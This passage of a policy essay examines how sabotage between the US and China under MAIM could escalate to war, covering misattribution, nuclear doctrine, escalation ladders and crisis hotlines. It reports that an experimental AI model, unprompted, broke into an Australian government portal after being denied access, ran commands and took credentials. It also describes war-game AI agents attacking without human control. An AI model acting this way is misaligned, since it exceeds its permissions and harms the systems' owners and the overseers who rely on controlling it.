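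The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI was acting without human control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. They recognized that they could not mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

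One week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. If the American government had blamed China, it would have spent that week preparing to fight the country whose help it most needed. The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward a more aggressive response, which is dangerous when they are equally uncertain about who is attacking. They found some measures that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Like RAND's "Two Moonshots" simulation, the exercise is better evidence of how officials reason than of how often they would blame the wrong country.

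An AI system has already broken into a government's computers without anyone ordering it to. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. An experimental model got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached medical records, and says related activity on three other agencies' websites did not expose sensitive records.

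The Australian government gives a different date for the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it on July 18. His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agent broke in after the portal denied it information, and that nobody had asked it to. Australia's security agencies didn't notice the breach. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a department's general address. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days later.

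News of the breach broke during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the breach raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts that no political leader had decided on. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Chinese investigators had found the intrusion themselves, they would have seen a leading American AI company's system stealing government passwords. Washington could have explained truthfully that a model had misbehaved in training, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe it.

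The real incident was much milder because Australia is an American ally, the data were not very sensitive, and the company reported the breach itself. The incident is good evidence that an AI can accidentally commit the kind of breach a spy would, but it is not evidence of how a rival would respond.

### Mistaking espionage for preparation to attack

Spying on a laboratory's training runs requires much the same access as sabotaging them. Suppose Chinese engineers find American malware in the system that controls a data center's cooling. The malware may be there to estimate how hard the machines are working, which would reveal whether a large training run is under way, but it could also shut down the site.

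China's leaders must then guess whether the malware is meant for espionage or an attack. If they think it is espionage, they can remove the malware and complain. If they think an attack is days away, they may want to use their own access to American networks before the Americans find and close it. American leaders would see the resulting cyberattack as unprovoked and would probably conclude that China had been planning one all along. MAIM would make such discoveries more common, because it requires rivals to watch each other's projects closely and keep sabotage ready.

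Governments have tolerated a great deal of this so far. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. They believed the group meant to disrupt them in a future crisis. The United States removed malware from hundreds of routers, published technical details and protested, but did not use force. But it made the discovery in a fairly calm period, and American leaders might have been less patient if they had found the same malware while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan.

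Bad intelligence can also set a military operation in motion without any hostile act by the other side. In September 2026, CNN reported that this had happened that spring, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the evidence more closely.

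According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look properly checked. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

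This account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required many more decisions after a boarding. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding without consent could more easily have led to shooting.

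The episode was unrelated to an AI race, but it closely resembles the false alarms that MAIM would have to cope with. The military rushed to respond to a report of a dangerous technology, and someone checked the evidence only when the operation was well advanced. A cyberattack on a data center could be over before anyone checked the evidence behind it.

### Retaliation that overshoots

A government that has correctly identified its attacker still has to choose a response. It usually wants one strong enough to discourage another attack but not so strong that it starts a war. However, the two sides may judge the strength of a response differently.

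Suppose an American attack destroys a tenth of China's AI computing power. The United States has about seven times as much as China, so if China destroys the same amount in return, the United States loses only about 1.4% of its total, which would hardly affect the race. To destroy a tenth of American computing power, China would have to destroy about seven times as much as it lost. China could consider that proportionate, while the United States saw it as a sevenfold escalation and felt that it had to respond in kind.

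Attacks can also do more damage than their planners intended. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. A worm meant for one data center could likewise spread to hospitals or banks, and their government would have to decide whether the spread was an accident.

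Even a carefully limited response can go wrong. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq but warned the Iraqi government beforehand. The missiles injured many Americans but killed none, and neither government escalated further. A few hours after the attack, however, an Iranian air defense crew that was expecting American retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. If the plane had been American, the two governments might have found it much harder to avoid further escalation.

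### Entanglement with military and nuclear systems

Strategists call civilian, military and nuclear systems "entangled" when they share sites, networks or power supplies, so that an attack on one hits another. An attacker might choose a data center because it trains advanced models, without knowing that it also carries military traffic. Commanders who lose an intelligence tool or a communications link must then decide whether the attack was meant to blind them. If they think it was, they will prepare for a larger attack, and the original attacker may mistake those preparations for plans to strike first.

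Many cloud data centers already do both civilian and military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank, notes that the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on a public cloud. Some planned data centers would also be close to nuclear weapons facilities. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a plant makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons, and Savannah River, South Carolina, which supplies tritium for them. American officers who saw a missile heading for a data center at either site could reasonably think that the weapons plant was the target.

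The weapons are entangled too. American B-2 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, so Chinese officers who detected one heading for a data center could not tell which kind it had. The United States would have the same problem with China's longest-range missiles, as Delaney points out.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers are the best real example of an attacker that did not know what it was hitting. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two of the company's data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged. RUSI attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike, while *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts the site among those that Iran hit. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site deliberately, to identify what such centers did for the enemy's military and intelligence operations,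 which, if true, suggests that Iran attacked without knowing the site's military value.

The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's model Claude, but Kahn reports that it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. The data centers went offline, and civilians across the region had trouble with banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centers outside the conflict area. Afterwards, another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

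RUSI's analysts consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. They suggest that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states and make ordinary people feel the war. They add that the law of war offers such sites little practical protection. An army may attack a site that serves both soldiers and civilians if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. But an attacker can hardly judge this, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work from one building to another.

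Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so its strikes can't show whether an attack on a data center would start a war between countries at peace. They also can't show how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its own territory. And because Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project, they can't show whether bombing would stop one.

### What nuclear doctrine implies

The United States has deliberately kept open the option of answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main public statement of nuclear policy, reserved their use for "extreme circumstances". These could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review omitted this list but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances", and still gave nuclear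 weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear strategic attacks.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack or conventional strike. But in its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command, or that did damage comparable to a nuclear strike. This is a rival's assessment, but some Chinese strategists have also debated whether the promise should have exceptions.

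Wrecking a single data center would fall far short of either country's threshold for using nuclear weapons, but shutting down half a country's power grid to stop its data centers might cross it. The risk of nuclear war therefore depends heavily on how far the damage spreads and whether it affects nuclear forces. It is less clear what either government would do if it believed that losing the AI race would itself make its nuclear weapons useless, because neither wrote its doctrine with that possibility in mind.

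### Fear of losing the ability to strike back

A cyberattack on AI projects could make a government worry about its missiles even if the attacker never touched them. Suppose American hackers disable several Chinese data centers, and a communications link to a Chinese missile brigade happens to fail the same week. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, by the Pentagon's 2024 estimate, while the United States has about 3,700, so Chinese leaders have more reason than American leaders to fear losing their arsenal in a first strike. In this scenario, they order mobile launchers out of their bases and put crews on alert.

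These are defensive measures, but American satellites would show missiles on the move. American officers would have to decide whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them, knowing that the launchers would soon be much harder to find. Each side could start to think that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads arrive. This would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground but would leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

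War games suggest that overconfidence in a cyberweapon may be a greater danger than fear of one. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players manage a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system might be vulnerable. Fear of this vulnerability did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first, although it encouraged some to automate launches or delegate the authority to order them. Teams that had the cyberweapon tended to be overconfident and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

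If real leaders behave the same way, the state with the best AI hackers may be more dangerous than the state that fears them. Fearon warns that nobody can rehearse a disarming attack, which should make such a state cautious, but the players with a promising weapon do not seem to have been that cautious.

### Spread to Taiwan

Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, so China could try to slow American AI by blockading the island instead of bombing data centers in Virginia. A blockade would avoid an attack on American soil, and Beijing might consider it the milder option. But the United States would have to decide whether to break the blockade while its navy faced China's, and Taiwan is already the dispute most likely to lead to war between the two countries.

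Sabotage elsewhere could also set off a conflict over Taiwan by mistake. Suppose China disables an American data center while its navy is holding a large exercise near the island. American officials have warned for years that Chinese hackers would attack infrastructure at the start of an invasion, so they might think one had begun and send ships. China could see those ships as an attempt to support Taiwanese independence and act before more arrived. The players in RAND's cyberattack exercise similarly connected a Chinese attack on Los Angeles with the Taiwan Strait.

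The same act of sabotage is therefore much more dangerous in some months than in others. A government could wait for a quiet month, but it might not want to if it feared that a rival was about to complete an intelligence recursion.

### Do cyberattacks escalate?

Experience with cyberattacks is fairly reassuring. Erica and Shawn Lonergan's *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) argues that cyberattacks rarely lead to more serious conflict. Most do limited and temporary damage, and because they are secret, the victim can often ignore them without losing face. They also take a long time to prepare, so a government that wants to hit back quickly may not have a suitable one ready. Leaders sometimes use them to avoid violence. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian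 military computers instead.

Kreps and Schneider found similar restraint in public opinion. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), they asked Americans how the United States should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Schneider also studied war games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016. Players usually waited to launch cyberattacks until conventional fighting had started, and showed little interest in responding with force to cyberattacks against them.

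This evidence applies best to milder sabotage, such as secretly corrupting a training run, which is much like the incidents the Lonergans describe. It applies much less to an attack that a government believes will decide whether it survives as an independent power. None of the past attacks had stakes like that, and Kreps and Schneider surveyed citizens, who don't decide how a government responds. The research on cyberattacks also provides little evidence about missile strikes.

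A more basic problem for MAIM is that cyberattacks have been fairly safe largely because they have been weak. Hendrycks and colleagues want cyberattacks strong enough to stop a superpower's most important project. If governments build such weapons, they will remove one of the main reasons to expect restraint.

A record of cyberattacks that didn't lead to war also can't rule out a small risk. If 300 cyberattacks between rival states each carried a 1% risk of war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them led to war. So 300 attacks without a war would be good evidence against a risk of several percent per attack, but much weaker evidence against a risk of 1% or less.

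### How small risks add up

Even a small risk of war per clash matters because rivals would probably clash many times. If each clash has a probability r of leading to war, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one war in n clashes is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a 2% risk per clash, the chance of at least one war in 20 clashes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

| Risk of war per clash | After 5 clashes | After 20 clashes | After 50 clashes |
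|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

In an earlier example, a state that was behind in AI attacked its rival every four months. If both sides did this, they would reach 20 clashes in a little over three years.

The risks from each clash are probably not independent, which could raise or lower the total risk. If the two governments learned from each clash, and a 2% risk of war halved after every five, the total over 20 clashes would fall to 17%. If each clash left them angrier, and the risk rose by 0.2 percentage points each time, the total would be about 55%. The risk may also be constant but unknown. If it were equally likely to be zero or 4% per clash, the total would be 28%, and each peaceful clash would be evidence that the risk was zero.

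Nobody knows how likely any kind of sabotage is to lead to war. The risk is probably well below 2% for a secretly corrupted training run and could be far above it for a missile strike on American or Chinese soil. Even a low risk per clash could add up. With six clashes a year for ten years, the risk from each would have to be under 0.18% to keep the total below 10%. Halving the number of clashes would reduce the total about as much as halving the risk of each, since ten clashes at 2% and twenty at 1% both give a total of about 18%.

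## Could an agreed escalation ladder and crisis channels contain a clash?

Rivals that expect to clash repeatedly can lower the risk of war by making each clash easier to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree in advance on how serious each kind of sabotage is. Hotlines and other crisis channels would let a government explain an attack, disown it or ask about it before anyone retaliated.

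### Kahn's 44 rungs

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularized the escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965), which describes one with 44 rungs. On the lowest rung, an "ostensible crisis", the two sides hint that a dispute could become serious. They fight a large conventional war on rung 12, cross the threshold of nuclear use after rung 20, and fire everything they have on rung 44.

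More than half of the rungs are therefore nuclear, which many readers found grotesque. Kahn wanted to challenge the belief that one nuclear explosion would automatically lead to all-out nuclear war, because leaders who believed it might not look for a way to stop. He marked six thresholds where leaders would be likely to pause, such as the one between attacking military targets and attacking cities. He didn't expect a real crisis to follow the rungs in order, since leaders could skip some or climb back down.

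Thresholds can also help enemies bargain while they fight. During the Korean War, American bombers largely stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and both sides could see this. Schelling argued that rivals tend to settle on conspicuous limits like this one, because a vaguer limit, such as "moderate bombing", would leave them arguing over whether someone had broken it.

### A ladder for AI sabotage

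Hendrycks and colleagues offer an example ladder for MAIM, with thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attack, followed by escalation to broader hostilities. The last column of the table adds ways a victim might misread each step.

| Highest threshold crossed | Examples | What the victim might think |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | The spies are preparing sabotage |
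| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | The equipment is faulty, or the rival is about to take the lead |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code | The rival is attacking the civilian power supply |
| Kinetic | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants | A war has begun |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI | The rival wants to cripple the country |

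An agreed ladder should make the more alarming interpretations of sabotage less likely. If Chinese engineers found that someone had deleted a laboratory's code, their government could conclude that the United States wanted to stop one project and had chosen not to use missiles. For this to work, the readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. A government that thought its rival had never heard of the ladder could not count on the rival to see a cyberattack as limited.

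### Would both sides see the same ladder?

The example ladder puts the theft of model weights below a cyberattack on a data center. An American official might reverse the order, because a company can repair a damaged cooling system in a few weeks but can't make stolen weights secret again.

Chinese officials might object to the ladder because it leaves out American export controls on chips, which probably slow Chinese AI more than any sabotage has. The US Commerce Department tightened these controls again in November 2026, in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. If Beijing regarded such controls as an attack on its AI projects and retaliated with covert sabotage, Washington would think China had struck first.

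After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments both endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but attached different meanings to the phrase. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the White House presented a package of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. The difference did no harm at the summit, but a similar disagreement over what an escalation threshold means could do great harm in a crisis.

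Gradual escalation has also failed as a way of communicating. From 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam in stages, sparing some targets and pausing several times to encourage talks. Hanoi used the pauses to repair roads and move supplies. Its leaders may have understood the message and rejected it, in which case an agreed ladder would have made no difference.

### Would a ladder encourage sabotage?

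If both sides are confident that a conflict won't reach the top of the ladder, they may feel safer fighting near the bottom. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, usually credited to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who described it in 1965. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and the two countries fought for about two months. India kept its aircraft on its own side, and the war stayed limited. Nuclear weapons probably helped to limit it, but they may also have made Pakistan's generals bolder.

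An agreement that covert sabotage falls short of war could similarly make sabotage routine. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ladder the two countries would sabotage each other 6 times, with a 1% risk of war each time, for a total risk of about 6%. If a ladder halved the risk from each attack but tripled the number of attacks to 18, the total risk would rise to almost 9%. In this example, the ladder would make war less likely only if the number of attacks less than doubled.

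Supporters of MAIM could reply that the threat of sabotage is supposed to be believable, and that occasional low-level attacks keep it believable. They might also welcome the resulting delays to dangerous projects. But the attacks would have to be aimed at those projects, and an agency with permission to corrupt training runs may also corrupt runs that its government does not fear. Because the ladder ranks only methods of attack, it would need a second rule about targets to protect an ordinary commercial model from an attack that both sides regard as mild.

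### Secret attacks and public commitments

Covert sabotage that passes for a hardware fault can't serve as a warning, so the lower part of the MAIM ladder can't be used for bargaining as Kahn's could. But a state can hide an act from the public while letting its enemy detect it. Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions in the Korean War, and American officials knew but kept quiet because they feared that an angry public would demand a wider war. Austin Carson describes such tacit cooperation in *Secret Wars* (2018). A saboteur could likewise leave enough traces for the rival's intelligence agency to identify it, and rely on the rival's government to say nothing. This would be harder in AI than it was over Korea, because employees of a private company would probably find the damage first, and some of them might talk to reporters.

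Publishing a ladder would remove some of the confusion but could make it harder for leaders to back down. Fearon has argued that public threats are more believable because leaders suffer politically if they don't follow through. Fear of that damage can also push a leader into an attack he no longer thinks wise. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin the following year, he prepared air strikes but then accepted a Russian-backed deal to remove the weapons. The deal destroyed most of Syria's declared stockpile without a strike, but critics accused Obama for years of having damaged American credibility. A president might carry out a later threat to avoid the same criticism.

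The two governments could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the ladder privately, since it only has to be common knowledge between them. They could also describe each rung as something a state might do, without promising any particular response. That would leave leaders freer to stop, but it would also weaken the threat the ladder is supposed to support.

### Actors that ignore the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a clear ladder has little value if extremist groups or rogue regimes acquire large numbers of AI chips, which is one reason they want to prevent smuggling. A terrorist group has no data centers worth threatening and may welcome a war between superpowers. It would need far fewer chips to run a stolen model than to train one, and could use the model to attack an American laboratory while imitating Chinese hackers.

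Chip controls would reduce this danger but not remove it, since criminals and small states can carry out serious cyberattacks without many chips. An escalation ladder helps a government interpret an attack that its rival chose to make, but AI systems can also act without orders, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Australian government websites in 2026. In such cases, the government that appears responsible needs a quick way to explain what happened.

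### What hotlines have done

In October 1962, Khrushchev's offer to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The next year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals. It used teleprinters rather than telephones to give leaders time to think and reduce translation mistakes.

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer. The hotline made both the reassurance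 and the threat faster and clearer.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, aiming guns and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when some 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean, their captains mostly kept to the rules. But the agreement did not settle where ships were allowed to go, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately rammed two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route.

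Under the agreement, captains could also see each other's ships, and a collision left little doubt about who was involved. A rule against corrupting training runs would be much harder to apply, because both sides would deny involvement at the annual meeting.

The American and Russian governments extended their crisis links to cover cyberattacks in 2013. They added a telephone line between senior security officials and agreed to send warnings through centers that already handled nuclear notifications. In October 2016 the Obama administration used those centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Democrats continued to leak after the warning. American officials found no sign that Russia had altered any votes, but it is unclear whether the warning was the reason.

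Notifying a government also doesn't guarantee that the right people hear about it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia and other countries in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and an aide brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. OpenAI's email to an Australian department's general address was a much less dangerous example of the same problem.

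Governments may also fail to use a channel when they are at fault. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two militaries had a hotline, but India reportedly did not use it to warn Pakistan, and took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. The missile carried no warhead and killed no one. Pakistan chose not to retaliate, but it had to decide without an explanation from India.

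### Unanswered calls to Beijing

Chinese officials have often been hard to reach during crises with the United States. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, they would not take the American ambassador's calls for hours. They also refused calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the military hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

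Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the Chinese chain of command for delays in crisis communication. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes her as saying that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, a better hotline would help little unless the official who answers it has permission to say something useful before the leadership has met.

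Beijing also withholds talks to show displeasure. It suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that China's defense minister refused to meet his American counterpart in November 2024, the first such breakdown in a year. Chinese officials have compared crisis rules to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they suspect that safer encounters would encourage more American patrols near their coast. This objection is a version of the stability–instability paradox and has some merit, but refusing such rules hasn't stopped the patrols.

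### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The refusal in November 2024 came days after Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most of the progress on AI has come since the two countries' leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed AI there and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

The first AI dialogue followed in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US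 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, although the Chinese statement gave few details.

U.S. and Chinese military officials met in Washington for two days in November. The American side said they had discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Chinese spokesman said the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). Neither account mentions a signed memorandum. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month and reviewed each country's own rules for encounters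 at sea and in the air.

The AI incident channel is less developed than these military talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that it would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel came out of talks between Bessent and China's vice premier for economic affairs. Sabotage of a data center would involve intelligence agencies and armed forces, so an alert sent through economic officials might reach the people planning a response too late.

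After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement could prevent some accidents, but it would not prevent sabotage, because a human can order it. An intelligence agency might also decide that secretly corrupting a training run did not count as a "major" military action.

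### Confidence without arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), whose research found that cyberattacks rarely escalate, points out that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. It would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power. She therefore regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

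The agreement was probably possible because it was modest. An alert channel doesn't require either Trump or Xi to give anything up. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

But the channel suits accidents much better than MAIM. A government might report that one of its companies' models had escaped from a test, because it would prefer embarrassment to retaliation, but it won't report its own covert sabotage. In a standoff based on sabotage, the channel would be most useful for showing that a suspicious event was not an attack, and a government that regularly carried out such attacks would find this hard.

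In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed more specific safeguards in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of automation.

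Jiang's hotline addresses a problem that older hotlines did not have to handle. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country's AI might treat the response as an attack. They could exchange several rounds of responses before anyone picked up a telephone. Sisson's rule would help by forcing a pause before the most dangerous step. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

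The protections Jiang wants for critical infrastructure, including energy, would also conflict with MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues list power plants among the targets on their ladder. The two governments would have to decide whether a power plant that supplies both a data center and a city is a legitimate target. Ruling out such plants would make sabotage less effective, but it would also remove one of the most likely ways for a limited attack to be mistaken for a general one.

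### One attack, with and without a channel

Suppose China's leaders approve a slow, deniable attack on one AI training run, and a Chinese intelligence agency plants malware that makes chips fail in an American data center. But the malware spreads to a nearby power plant and shuts it down, blacking out a city and an air base. The agency meant to cross only the covert threshold, but to American officials this looks like an overt attack on the US military.

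If there is no working channel, American investigators link the code to China within a day, and the Pentagon calls the Chinese defense ministry, but nobody there has permission to answer. China's leaders spend two days finding out what went wrong. Officials in Washington can't tell whether the blackout is the whole attack or the start of a move against Taiwan, so they put forces in the Pacific on alert. On the third day, the United States disables a Chinese data center and the power plant that supplies it, which American officials consider an equal response. Chinese leaders, who had approved only some chip failures, think the United States has skipped a rung, and they now have to respond to an attack on their power supply while American forces are on alert.

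With a working channel, a Chinese duty officer answers within the hour. He has standing permission to say that his government is investigating and plans no attack on American forces. Without taking his word for it, the Americans ask for help in stopping the malware and warn that they will treat another blackout as deliberate. Beijing doesn't want to confess, but it can send technical details that let engineers restart the plant, or quietly switch off the malware. American officials can check within hours that the malware has stopped. They may still impose sanctions or corrupt a Chinese training run in return, but they have less reason to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

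The help matters more than the denial, because China would deny planning a larger attack whether or not it was planning one. Suppose the Americans initially put the chance of a larger attack at 60%. They think Beijing would be 80% likely to help if it were not planning one, but only 20% likely if it were. Receiving help should lower their estimate to 27%, and an outright refusal should raise it to 86%. Silence should leave it at 60% if Chinese officials tend to go silent in any crisis. Frightened officials could easily mistake that silence for a refusal, and a channel that someone reliably answers would prevent this mistake.

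The channel would not have prevented the original sabotage, and it works only if China wants to limit the damage. A government preparing a larger attack could use the same channel to buy time. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy in person that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, when Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles there.

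## Would building data centers away from cities make war less likely or less deadly?

Moving a data center away from people reduces the harm from an attack without the rival's cooperation, whereas a crisis channel works only if the rival answers and tells the truth. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend building large data centers far from population centers. They borrow the idea, known as city avoidance, from nuclear strategy.

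### Sparing cities in nuclear strategy

In the 1960s the US Air Force put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, mostly under farms and ranches on the Great Plains. It chose the Plains partly to spare cities, but also because land there was cheap and the distance from the coasts gave more warning of missiles fired from Soviet submarines. It was still willing to surround Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock with silos for its larger Titan II missiles.

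Building missile silos far from cities gave people only limited protection. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on the silos alone could kill up to 20 million Americans, mainly through radioactive fallout. A conventional missile strike on a data center would cause no fallout, so even a few miles of empty land would protect most people from the blast.

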